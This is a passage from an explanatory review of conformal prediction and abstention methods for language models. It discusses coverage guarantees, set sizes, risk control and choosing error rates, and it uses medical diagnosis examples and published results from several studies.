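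These results depend on an automatic rule that accepted an answer if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or more. Two treatment plans that differ only in the dose of a drug might well pass as similar, so the model's failure rate on medical questions could be higher than measured. Li and colleagues also report that the 20 samples generally contained an acceptable answer more often than the model's single best answer was acceptable. This comparison is a fair measure of what the model can produce, but 20 tries have an advantage over one, and a user would still have to find the acceptable answer among them.

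### Answers the model never wrote

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) makes any error rate reachable by adding a candidate called "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers the model didn't write. A set that includes this label always counts as covering the right answer. At α = 5%, the guarantee is therefore that at least 95% of sets contain either the right answer or a warning that it may not be among those listed.

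The method is meant to use the warning only where it is needed. It estimates the "missing mass", the probability that the right answer is one the model hasn't written. The classical Good–Turing formula estimates this by dividing the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. Suppose ten samples for the breathless patient give pneumonia four times, pulmonary embolism twice, heart failure twice, and asthma and pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) once each. Two answers appeared only once, so the estimate is 2/10, or 20%.

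The researchers derived a similar formula for how much one more sample would help. It uses the number of answers seen exactly twice:

expected fall in missing mass = 2 × (answers seen twice) / (number of samples)².

Here that is 2 × 2/100, or 4 percentage points. The method keeps sampling until the expected fall drops below a threshold, which the developer sets to keep the average number of samples within a chosen limit. Questions with widely scattered answers therefore tend to get more samples than questions on which the model keeps giving the same answer.

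The method scores each sampled answer as one minus its estimated probability, and the "Everything Else" warning as two minus the missing mass. Sampled answers score between 0 and 1 and the warning scores between 1 and 2, so the warning enters the set only when the threshold is above 1. In the hospital's case, 92 calibration questions score at most 1 and the eight failures score above 1. At α = 5%, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, which is the fourth smallest among the failures. A new question gets the warning if its missing mass is at least as high as that of the failure with this score.

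Noorani and colleagues compared their method with the two earlier ones, using the same average number of samples for each. They added the "Everything Else" label to the older methods, which weren't designed for it. The table gives the share of sets that needed the label:

| Task and target coverage | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Missing-mass method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems, 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
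| Naming geometric shapes, 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Working out dates, 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

Each task had only 250 to 300 questions, and the arithmetic figures had standard deviations of 11 to 26 points across random splits. None of the tasks was medical or financial, and each question had a single right answer that a program could match exactly. For free text, another language model has to group answers by meaning. Grouping "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" separately, as if they were different diagnoses, could inflate the missing mass.

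The estimate also describes what the model might write next, not what the patient has. If all ten samples are "pneumonia", the estimated missing mass is zero even if the patient has a blood clot. The coverage guarantee still holds because the calibration set includes such cases, but these patients are the least likely to get the warning. The 5% of sets that miss the correct diagnosis will therefore tend to be those where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

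### Training a model to write several answers

Training can make this repetition worse. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and a program rewards the right ones. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit pneumonia with a probability of 40% and pulmonary embolism with a probability of 35%. If the reward is for one right answer, always answering "pneumonia" gets the highest average reward, so training makes "pulmonary embolism" rarer in the model's samples. Methods that rely on sampling then have fewer distinct answers to choose from.

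In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) changed the reward to the number of correct answers in a single response, which must contain a fixed number of different answers. If two answers are the same, the reward is zero. In a second version, the model also states a confidence for each answer, and the reward falls by the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A confidence of 0.7 gives a squared gap of 0.09 if the answer is correct and 0.49 if it is wrong. On average, this penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct.

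They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of patient descriptions that each come with a list of plausible diagnoses. A diagnosis counted as right if it was on that list, which had nine entries for one patient in the paper. The table shows the versions without stated confidences:

| Training | How the model gave three answers | Coverage measure | Top-answer accuracy | Tokens used |
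|---|---|---|---|---|
| For one answer | Three separate samples | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| For one answer | One list, on request | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| For three answers | One list | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |

Training for three answers raised the coverage measure and used just over half as many tokens as separate sampling. But the first answer on the list was right less often than the answer from the model trained to give one. The researchers saw the same drop when they asked the single-answer model to list three, so asking for a list may explain it better than the new training does. When they drew 30 answers per patient from each model, the model trained for lists gave about eight different diagnoses on average, and the single-answer model gave about four.

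The paper's formula defines the 0.79 as the share of the three listed diagnoses that are right, but its results table labels it the average number right. Neither is what coverage means elsewhere in this field, which is the share of lists that contain a right answer. The average number is more likely, because the same measure exceeds 1 on programming tasks, which a share can't do. Also, if 79% of all listed diagnoses were right but only 42% of the first ones were, the second and third would have to be right about 97% of the time. An appendix gives a different figure, 0.68, for lists of three. If 0.79 is an average number, at most 79% of the lists contain a right diagnosis, whereas at least 79% do if it is a share.

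The version with confidences showed the same pattern, with 0.77 against 0.65 on the coverage measure and 0.43 against 0.55 for the top answer. On DDXPlus, its confidence in the top answer differed from its accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. On trivia questions with some of the necessary information removed, the gap was 31 points, compared with 13 for a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. The model that gave lists tended to make its three confidences add up to one, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. Such confidences leave no probability for any other answer, so a physician reading the list would see no sign that the diagnosis might be something else.

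Puri and colleagues say that their model learns to write the most likely answers, with no guarantee that these include the right one at any fixed rate. The list also has three entries however hard the case is. A developer could add a coverage guarantee by using held-out cases to calibrate a cut-off on the stated confidences, but the limit from sampling would still apply. If 0.79 is the average number of right diagnoses per list, at least 21% of the lists contain none, and no cut-off could bring the error rate below 21% unless the developer drew more lists.

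## Keeping sets small enough to inform, and when to withhold an answer

A prediction set that lists every option never leaves out the correct answer, so a hospital comparing two methods for producing sets has to measure how many options each method rules out as well as how often it leaves out the correct answer.

### Measures of informativeness

Researchers mostly report four figures:

- the average set size
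- the average size as a share of the options, which allows comparison between questions with four options and questions with five
- the share of sets that contain one answer
- the share of sets that contain every option

The average set size can mislead on its own. With four options per question, the average is 2.5 if half of the sets contain one option and half contain all four, but also if half contain two and half contain three. In the first case the physician gets a single answer half the time and no information otherwise, while in the second she can always rule out at least one option.

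Random selection is a natural benchmark for the share of the options a set includes. A program that picks options at random needs to include 90% of them to reach 90% coverage.

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, reports all four figures for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais, a model adapted for Arabic. The models answered 2,816 English exam questions from a collection called MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic ones from another collection. Across 24 combinations of model, language, error rate and type of probability, coverage was always within 0.6 percentage points of the target. The sets at 90% coverage were much less impressive:

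| Model and language | Accuracy of top answer | Average set size | Share of options | One-answer sets | All-option sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 2.51 | 63% | 23.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 3.26 | 78% | 4.9% | 39.6% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 3.44 | 86% | 1.1% | 55.3% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 3.68 | 89% | 0.2% | 66.6% |

On the Arabic questions, Jais did barely better than the random program. The two collections differ in subject and difficulty, so the results don't show that Arabic itself makes the sets larger.

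Sets that leave out at least one option also miss the correct answer more often than the target suggests, because a set with every option can't miss. For Qwen in English, 75.4% of sets leave something out and 9.5% of all sets miss, so about 13% of these shorter sets miss. For Jais in Arabic, the figure is about 30%. A physician who ignored Jais's full sets and relied on the rest would therefore have about 70% coverage, not 90%.

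On English questions, 83.8% of Qwen's one-answer sets were right when Mariya used the model's raw probabilities, and 86.7% were right after a correction for overconfidence. In Arabic, the correction raised the figure from 70.8% to 78.1%. The correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores for the options by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Without it, Qwen was badly overconfident, giving more than 99% confidence to 68.9% of its English answers when only 65.6% of those were right. The correction hardly changed the average set size, but it reduced the share of one-answer sets from 30.3% to 23.4% and the share of sets containing every option from 33.1% to 24.6%.

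### How sets shrink as models improve

More accurate models generally need shorter sets. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, measured this on about 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams, most with five options. They used two scores. The usual one is one minus an option's probability. The cumulative score adds up the probabilities of all the options that are at least as likely as the one in question, including that option. The table gives average set sizes at a 90% target for models that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning:

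| Model | Accuracy | Set size, usual score | Set size, cumulative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 1.94 | 4.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 2.32 | 3.36 |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 2.06 | 2.90 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 2.54 | 4.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 3.26 | 3.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 4.03 | 4.29 |

With the usual score, the average set shrank from about four options to about two as model accuracy rose from 38% to 82%. With the cumulative score, the most accurate model had the largest sets, probably because of overconfidence. If GPT-4.1 assigns 99% probability to the right answer, that answer's cumulative score is 0.99. When most calibration questions are like this, the threshold ends up near 1 and nearly every option gets into the set.

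Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step similarly enlarged its sets under the usual score, to an average of 4.59 options. When GPT-4o reasoned this way, its sets always contained all five options. This is probably because the models put almost all their probability on one option after reasoning. If such a model is wrong more than 10% of the time, the right answer has a probability near zero in more than 10% of calibration questions, and a threshold low enough to include those answers also includes every other option.

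GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models are far stronger. Machcha and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company doesn't release their token probabilities. A developer who wants prediction sets from one of these models has to sample answers instead.

Once accuracy rises above the coverage target, the top answer alone meets the target. If a model is right 95% of the time, the usual procedure at α = 10% returns some empty sets, because it drops top answers to lower coverage to 90%. Prediction sets then help only with a stricter target or harder questions, such as those in *Hx2Dx* (2026), which tested seven models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to question a simulated patient, and the best, GLM 5.3 Flash, reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4% of cases. For 90% coverage, the other candidates in its sets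 would have to include an acceptable diagnosis in at least another 36% of cases.

### Better scores and fewer duplicates

A developer who can't get a better model may still get smaller sets by using a better score. The method in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) asks each question in several wordings and averages the scores for each option, so an option that looks likely under only one wording gets a worse score. One version needs only the probabilities a commercial service might provide. With this version, Qwen3-8B's sets were smaller on all five datasets than with either of the two scores above. Average set size ranged from 1.76 to 4.38 options, and coverage from 88% to 94%. The method requires an extra call to the model for every wording.

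A better score doesn't always make a set small enough to use. In one comparison at α = 5%, *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports average set sizes 9% to 19% smaller than the standard procedure's. But one of those averages fell only from 24.7 candidates to 21.4, still too many for a person to review.

When a model answers in free text, merging answers that mean the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", shortens the set without losing information. But merging "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" would hide a difference that matters for treatment. It would also inflate measured coverage, because the merged entry would count as correct whichever type the patient had.

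Small sets after merging can also be a bad sign, so set size means little unless coverage is reported with it. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) groups sampled answers by meaning and compares six ways of building sets from the groups. With Qwen3-8B and a 90% coverage target, sets from its own method averaged 1.82 answers on a trivia dataset and 1.30 on a dataset of ambiguous questions, but coverage was only 81.1% and 66.7%. On each of the four datasets, at least five of the six methods had identical coverage, which suggests that the sampled answers limited coverage.

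### Asking for the missing fact

Sometimes a set is large because the question lacks a needed fact. Machcha and colleagues had a language model remove the most important clue from each exam question. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 69.1%, and its average set grew from 1.94 options to 2.65. A system that could get the missing clue from the patient should be able to reverse much of this.

The answers in a set can show which fact to look for. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) gives an example from a breast cancer classifier, not a chatbot. For one patient, the set contained the label "indeterminate" and two subtypes that differ in their level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. Unlike a single label, this set suggests testing for HER2 before choosing a treatment.

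Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a procedure for choosing questions:

1. List the questions the system could ask next.
2. For each question, simulate a few possible answers and build the prediction set that would follow each one.
3. Ask the question with the smallest average set.
4. Add the real answer to the conversation and repeat, stopping when the estimated uncertainty hardly differs from one question to another.

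An older version of the procedure chooses questions by entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. Entropy is unreliable when those probabilities are wrong, whereas set sizes at least depend on a threshold calibrated on real cases.

In a guessing game with 20 animals, the new version named the right animal 83% of the time with free-text answers, compared with 65% for the entropy version. Both asked about ten questions per game. With only "yes" or "no" answers, the new version was right 37% of the time and the entropy version 31%, while a third method that plans several questions ahead reached 57%.

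Chan and colleagues also tried medical exam questions, with one copy of Llama-3.1-8B playing the doctor and another the patient. The new version was more accurate than the entropy version in internal medicine and pediatrics. The two did about equally well in neurology, where the sets fell short of their target coverage, probably because there were only 36 calibration cases.

Every possible question in the medical test had an answer, because the researchers wrote the questions from facts in each patient's record. This made the test easier than a real consultation, where the patient may not know the answer and finding it may take a blood test or a scan. The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over randomly generated conversations of a given length, not for the particular questions that the procedure chooses.

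### Answering with a broader category

If no further fact is available, the system can replace a long list with a category that contains everything on the list. Suppose a model predicts a company's credit rating and the set is A, A− and BBB+. All three are investment grade, so an investor who is allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds can act on the category just as well as on the list. Coverage can't fall, because the category includes everything in the set.

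Researchers call the general approach conformal structured prediction. The developer arranges the answers in a tree, with specific answers at the bottom and broader categories above them. The program starts at the most likely answer and moves up the tree until the category's combined probability reaches a threshold, which the developer calibrates on past cases. The output is therefore always a named category rather than a mix of unrelated answers.

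Replacing a set with a broader category loses precision. "Investment grade" also includes AAA, which was not in the model's set, and a lender setting an interest rate would want the narrower list. The category also has to suit the decision. The breathless patient's set contained pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure, and the smallest familiar category that includes all three is roughly "heart and lung disease". These conditions need different treatments, so the list would be more useful to the physician.

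### Answering only the cases the model is sure of

When none of this makes the set short enough, the system can abstain, meaning that it gives no answer and passes the case to a person or another procedure. The simplest method ranks questions by the model's confidence and answers only those at the top. Mariya ranked them by the gap between the scores of the two leading options:

| Share of questions answered | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
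|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% wrong | 57.0% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 65.8% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 35.4% | 44.8% | 54.3% |

Qwen's error rate on questions in English fell from 43.9% to 9.8% when it answered only the fifth it was most confident about. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 200, get about 20 of those wrong, and leave the other 800 for someone else to answer.

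Prediction sets would make some use of those 800. At 90% coverage, 52% of Qwen's English sets contained two or three of the four options. The published averages imply that these sets averaged about 2.5 options and contained the right answer about 88% of the time, compared with about 62% for random sets of the same average size. A system that gives one answer or none discards this information.

Abstention works only if the model is more confident when it is right. In English, Qwen's confidence was higher for a randomly drawn right answer than for a randomly drawn wrong one 73% of the time. For Jais in Arabic, the figure was 58%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Jais chose option C for 59.6% of the Arabic questions, although C was right for only 23.7%, so part of its apparent confidence was a preference for that letter.

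A well-calibrated model can still have this problem. In Arabic, Jais's stated confidence after temperature scaling differed from its accuracy by only about four percentage points on average. But nearly all of its confidences were close to 30%, so they couldn't be used to separate the questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong.

Asking the model to decide whether to abstain works even worse. Machcha and colleagues added an explicit option to abstain to every question, and the GPT models never chose it, even when the key clue was missing. They also had people review how Qwen models responded to 49 questions with missing clues. The reviewers judged that a human expert would have abstained on 38 of the questions, but the models abstained on only five of those.

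### Calibrating the decision to abstain

A developer usually wants to promise a specific error rate among the answers given, not just a lower one. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, look for the lowest confidence threshold at which the error rate on the calibration set meets the promised rate with a small safety margin. They accept a threshold only if every stricter one also meets the rate, which guards against thresholds that pass by luck.

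The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set. The usual conformal proof doesn't apply because it requires the loss to move in one direction as the threshold rises. Rejecting a wrong answer lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but rejecting a right one raises it.

Lin and Dong set a target error rate of 15% and report 14.3% on questions about short passages, with 46.2% of answers kept, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, with 58.7% kept. These are averages over experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The MedMCQA result is hard to reconcile with Mariya's, in which the same Qwen model was wrong on 30.8% of MedMCQA questions when it answered only the 60% it was most confident about. Differences in the questions, the prompts and the compression of the model may explain some of the gap. A hospital should measure the error rate and the share of answers kept on its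 own cases before relying on either study's results.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user choose what share of questions the model should answer, then calculates a lower bound on how often those answers are right. Suppose the model would get 60% of questions right if it answered every one, the user wants it to answer half the questions, and 75% of its right answers fall in that half. Then 90% of the answers it gives are right (0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50).

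The method measures confidence partly from the model's internal activity, by estimating how much the layers thought to store facts contribute to an answer. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were right, the best result among the methods compared but too low for most medical uses. The bound treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, so it is only approximate when that set is small.

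Abstention and prediction sets can also work together. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, let the user say which sets are informative, for example those with at most two candidates. Their procedure then reports an informative set or nothing. For each permitted set it calculates

value = P / k + μ × (P − (1 − α)),

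where P is the set's combined probability according to the model and k is the number of candidates. The first term favours short, probable sets. The second penalizes sets whose probability is below the coverage target, and μ controls how heavily. The procedure reports the set with the highest value if that value is above zero. With α = 10% and μ = 1, the three emergency patients from the first section would get these results:

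| Patient | Value of best single diagnosis | Value of best pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and a wet cough | 0.34 | 0.405 | pneumonia, heart failure |
| Wheezing, with a history of asthma | 0.96 | 0.555 | asthma |
| Suddenly short of breath | −0.30 | −0.03 | nothing |

The developer raises μ from zero until the calibration set satisfies

(misses among reported sets + 1) / (reported sets + 1) ≤ α.

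If the procedure reports sets for 60 of 99 calibration patients, at most five of those sets may miss the correct diagnosis. This addresses the weakness in Mariya's short sets, because full lists no longer count towards coverage. The share of misses among reported sets stays within α as the calibration set grows, and a related version for batches of new cases has a guarantee with calibration sets of any size. The drawback is that the breathless patient gets no list, although three of the four diagnoses had a combined probability of 82%.

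### Deleting doubtful claims from a single answer

For a long answer such as a treatment summary, abstaining from the whole text wastes the parts that are right. Conformal factuality, a method from 2024 that Li and colleagues cite among earlier work, deletes doubtful claims and keeps the rest:

1. Split each past answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Have experts mark the false claims, and record the highest confidence of any false claim in each answer.
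3. Sort these figures and take the one at the usual conformal rank for α = 10%.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim whose confidence is at or below that threshold.

If the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, at least 90% of the shortened answers contain no false claim. But when the model assigns high confidence to false claims, the threshold is high and little text remains. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, so developers should report how many claims remain, just as they should report set size.

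Deleting claims can also make an answer more dangerous. Suppose a summary says that amoxicillin treats the patient's infection and that people allergic to penicillin must not take it. If the method deletes only the warning, the remaining claim is still true. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, and a guarantee against false claims does not prevent omissions.

### Choosing among one answer, a set and none

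If a missing fact would separate the candidates and is easy to get, the system should first ask for it. If all the candidates call for the same action, naming their shared category is enough. Otherwise, the developer can calculate the expected loss from giving the top answer and from giving the set, as in the earlier comparison of single answers and lists, and compare both with the expected loss from passing the case on, including any mistakes made there. The accuracy and coverage figures should come only from past cases with sets of the same length, because overall coverage overstates how often short sets contain the right answer. The system then chooses whichever output has the lowest expected loss, and it treats a list of every possible answer as no answer.

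Take the earlier costs of 100 for a miss, 2 for reviewing each candidate after the first and 10 for a specialist who is always right. For cases with two-candidate sets, suppose the top answer is right 70% of the time and the set contains the right answer 94% of the time. The expected costs are 0.30 × 100 = 30 for the top answer, 0.06 × 100 + 2 = 8 for the set and 10 for the specialist, so the physician should get the set. A set of six or more candidates is never worth showing, because reviewing it costs at least as much as the specialist.

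Even a one-answer set may be too unreliable to show. Qwen's one-answer sets were right for 86.7% of English questions, which gives an expected loss of 13.3. That is higher than the loss from referral, so these cases should go to the specialist too. But if the specialist is wrong 5% of the time, the loss from referral rises to 15, and showing the model's answer becomes the better choice.

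## Choosing the error rate

Many of the experiments described so far used an error rate of 5% or 10%. Wang and Dobriban, for example, write that they typically have a small value such as 5% in mind. These are conventional round numbers that nobody derived from the harm and expense of a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary scan. A hospital can do better by estimating both and choosing the error rate that minimizes their total.

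### Finding the cheapest rate

The earlier comparison of single answers and lists showed that another candidate is worth adding as long as

chance that it is the acceptable answer × miss cost > review cost.

Adding a candidate answer to the set lowers the error rate by the probability that the candidate is correct, so the rule for adding candidates also gives the point at which lowering the target error rate α stops being worthwhile.

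Suppose a hospital's past cases show that error rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 3.5% and 2% require sets of one, two, three, four and five candidates. Reviewing each candidate after the first costs 2 units. The table gives the average cost per case for three possible miss costs:

| Error rate | Candidates | Miss cost 10 | Miss cost 100 | Miss cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 12 | 102 |
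| 5% | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 54 |
| 3.5% | 4 | 6.35 | 9.5 | 41 |
| 2% | 5 | 8.2 | 10 | 28 |

With a miss cost of 100, the hospital should choose 5%. Adding the third candidate lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points, which saves 5 units for a review that costs 2, but adding the fourth saves only 1.5. With a miss cost of 10, even the second candidate isn't worth reviewing, so the single answer costs least. With a miss cost of 1,000, the 2% rate costs least. Because that is the lowest rate in the table, the hospital should try still lower ones. It should also consider referral, because a specialist who was always right and cost 10 units would cost much less than the 28 units at the 2% rate.

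Real prediction sets vary in length, so the developer needs to know the average set size at each error rate. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this relationship the set size curve. The developer can estimate it from past cases, but should choose α on one group of cases and set the final threshold on another. Using the same cases for both would favour an error rate at which those cases happened to give short sets and few misses, and results on new cases would probably be worse.

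The best error rate also depends on how the set is used. *Prune 'n Predict*, which removes unlikely options from a multiple-choice question and asks the model again, tested a range of error rates (α) with Llama-3 and Phi-3 models. Accuracy rose with α at first, because very small values removed too few options to help, then fell as the procedure removed the right answer more often.

### Testing the guesses

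The hospital can measure error rates and set sizes, but it usually has to guess the miss cost and often part of the review cost. It should check how much each guess can change before a different error rate becomes the best choice. In the table, 5% has the lowest total cost for any miss cost between 40 and about 133 or, if the miss cost is 100, for any review cost between 1.5 and 5. A rate of 3.5% is never the only best choice, because the fourth and fifth candidates each lower the error rate by 1.5 points, so if one is worth adding, both are.

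If the hospital can't decide between a miss cost of 100 and one of 1,000, it can compare the consequences of choosing the wrong error rate. Choosing 2% when the miss cost is 100 wastes 1 unit per case, while choosing 5% when it is 1,000 wastes 26. At any given error rate, average cost rises linearly with the miss cost, so a hospital that considers the two values equally likely can use their average, 550, and choose 2%.

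The measured figures are uncertain too. If the fourth candidate is right in 15 of 1,000 past cases, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.5%. With a miss cost of 100, adding the candidate is worthwhile only if that rate is above 2%, so even 1,000 cases aren't enough to decide. But the choice makes little difference when the rate is this close to the threshold.

Longer lists may also make readers worse at choosing. Suppose that when the right diagnosis is on the list, physicians pick it 95% of the time from a list of three but only 93% of the time from a list of four. If the fourth candidate raises coverage from 95% to 96.5%, the share of patients who get the right diagnosis still falls from 90.3% to 89.7%. Adding the fourth candidate then does harm, however serious a missed diagnosis is.

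### How low the rate can go

Based on costs, a hospital may want a lower error rate than it can guarantee. When the model writes its own candidate answers, the rate can't go below the share of questions for which none of its samples is acceptable. The size of the calibration set also limits the rate, even for multiple-choice questions. With n calibration cases, split conformal prediction can't guarantee a rate below 1/(n + 1) without listing every option. A rate of 5% therefore needs at least 19 cases, 2% needs 49 and 0.1% needs 999.

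A threshold based on the minimum number of cases can be unreliable. With 49 cases and α = 2%, the threshold is the highest of the 49 scores, so a single unusual patient determines it. If the cases are independent, there is about one chance in seven that the long-run error rate will be more than 4%, twice the target. With 999 cases, the standard deviation of the long-run error rate is about 0.4 percentage points. A hospital with only 49 cases should collect more before promising a 2% error rate, or promise a higher error rate.

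### When some misses are worse than others

The simplest way to account for differences in severity is to give each serious condition its own error rate, as Bi and colleagues did for the atypical group in their study of Parkinson's disease. For pulmonary embolism, the hospital repeats the cost calculation with the cost of missing an embolism, then sets the threshold for that diagnosis using only past patients who had one. The review cost has to include every patient whose list now contains pulmonary embolism, and most of them won't have it.

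Setting separate error rates requires a lot of data. An error rate of 1% for embolism requires at least 99 calibration patients with embolisms. If 2% of breathless patients have one, the hospital needs records of about 5,000 breathless patients. Large gaps in coverage can also remain within a group that has its own threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that sets with equal coverage for men and women overall may still have very different coverage for men and women in the same occupation. Their method adjusts the scores to narrow such gaps while keeping the coverage guarantee for each sex.

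Conformal risk control lets the developer handle all the conditions with one threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that it works for any loss that has an upper limit and shrinks as the set grows. The developer gives each miss a loss between 0 and 1 and chooses the smallest sets that satisfy

(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that if every miss has a loss of 1, the procedure is ordinary conformal prediction.

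Suppose a hospital assigns losses of 1 to a missed embolism, 0.2 to a missed pneumonia and 0.02 to a missed case of asthma. With 99 calibration cases and α = 2%, the total loss on those cases can be at most 1. That allows one missed embolism, five missed pneumonias or 50 missed cases of asthma. The guarantee covers only the average loss, so, unlike a class-specific error rate, it doesn't limit missed embolisms separately.

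The tolerance α no longer means a share of cases, which makes it easy to set too high. *CHOIR* (2026), a paper on predicting injury severity in road crashes, points out that the bound has no effect unless the tolerance is below the average loss from missing everything. For fatal injuries in its Texas test data, that average was 0.0031 because few crashes were fatal, so even the smallest sets would satisfy a seemingly strict tolerance of 1%. A tolerance below 0.0031 requires at least 322 calibration cases because of the 1/(n + 1) limit.

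Severity weights can also guide which question to ask a patient next. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose loss combines a penalty for a wrong leading diagnosis with a penalty for the weighted share of alternatives left off the list. Serious diagnoses have larger weights, so a question that keeps one of them on the list can lower the loss even if the leading diagnosis stays the same.

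Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, tested conformal risk control on records from a Boston hospital, using a language model that scored 300 classes of drugs. Patients often take several drugs, so the loss measured how close the list came to each one a doctor had prescribed. The loss used a standard classification that sorts drugs into broad groups and then narrower ones. A prescribed drug had a loss of 0 if its class was on the list, 0.25 if the closest listed class was one level away, and so on up to 1.

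One version of the method controlled the average loss across each patient's drugs. A stricter version controlled the average for the quarter of the patient's drugs that the list matched worst:

| Tolerance | Classes listed, average version | Prescribed classes included | Classes listed, strict version | Prescribed classes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 28.5 | 81% | 62.9 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 16.4 | 66% | 40.8 | 89% |
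| 0.35 | 11.7 | 55% | 30.9 | 83% |

The measured loss was just below the tolerance in all six cases. But nobody could review 63 drug classes for each patient, and the shorter lists left out many of the prescribed classes. The method also didn't make better lists of a given length. Listing the 16 highest-scoring classes for every patient gave an average loss of 0.221, compared with 0.244 for the calibrated lists of about the same size. The method's advantage is finding a cut-off for whatever tolerance the user states.

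Gu and colleagues also measured the effect of the added 1 in small calibration sets. With 25 patients and a tolerance of 0.25, the loss on test patients exceeded the tolerance in 13% of 100 trials with the added 1 and in 40% without it. Adding the 1 made the average list about two classes longer. The guarantee applies to the average loss over calibration sets, so the loss can exceed the tolerance in some trials without violating it.

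The loss measures similarity between drugs, not harm. Nitrofurantoin and amoxicillin are both antibacterials, so for the patient with a bladder infection and a severe penicillin allergy, a list with amoxicillin but without nitrofurantoin has a loss of 0.5. A list without any drug against infection has a loss of 1. Adding amoxicillin to that list therefore halves the loss, even though the drug could kill this patient. Gu and colleagues accept that the link between their loss and clinical harm needs more study.

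### What the rate means when experts disagree

For open-ended answers, α is the error rate under a rule that people wrote to decide which answers are acceptable. If 95% of the sets contain a treatment plan that at least one of three physicians accepts, but only 80% contain a plan that all three accept, the error rate is 5% under the loose rule and 20% under the strict one. The average miss would do less harm under the strict rule, because many of the sets that miss would still contain a plan that two of the three physicians accept.

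Mistakes in the reference answers can make very low error rates pointless. In the earlier example, seven of 99 calibration patients had wrong reference diagnoses, to which the model gave very low probabilities. Those seven scores rank 93rd to 99th. At α = 5% the threshold is the 95th score, which belongs to a wrong diagnosis, so the lists have to include diagnoses to which the model rightly gives very low probabilities. The lowest rate with a correct diagnosis at the threshold is 8%, and this hospital should recheck its records before trying a lower rate.

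Kiyani and colleagues treat α as the user's tolerance for risk, but the user isn't always the person harmed by a miss. A hospital pays for extra scans, while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed diagnosis. Suppose a miss means a loss of 1,000 for the patient and 100 for the hospital. A hospital that counts only its own loss will choose 5% from the earlier table, although the patient's loss would justify 2%. The company that sells the model doesn't directly bear the cost of scans or the harm from misses, and it may prefer short lists because they make the product look precise.

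The developer should therefore supply the set size curve and the lowest error rates that the data support, but shouldn't choose α alone. Physicians and patients can better judge how much harm a miss would do, and the staff who would do the reviews can estimate how much work they would take. Whoever is responsible for the results, such as a hospital's safety committee or a bank's risk committee, should then choose the rate and record the reasons before anyone sees the sets for new cases.

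### Fixing the length of the list instead

Sometimes the length of the list is the firmest constraint. A physician may have time to consider only three diagnoses, for example. The developer can then fix the length at three and report the resulting error rate, which is the share of past cases in which none of the model's top three candidates was acceptable.

If the physician has time for only three candidates, the error rate is 5%. With a miss cost of 1,000, the cost table gives 54 units per case for three candidates and 28 for five, so allowing time for two more would save 26 units per case.

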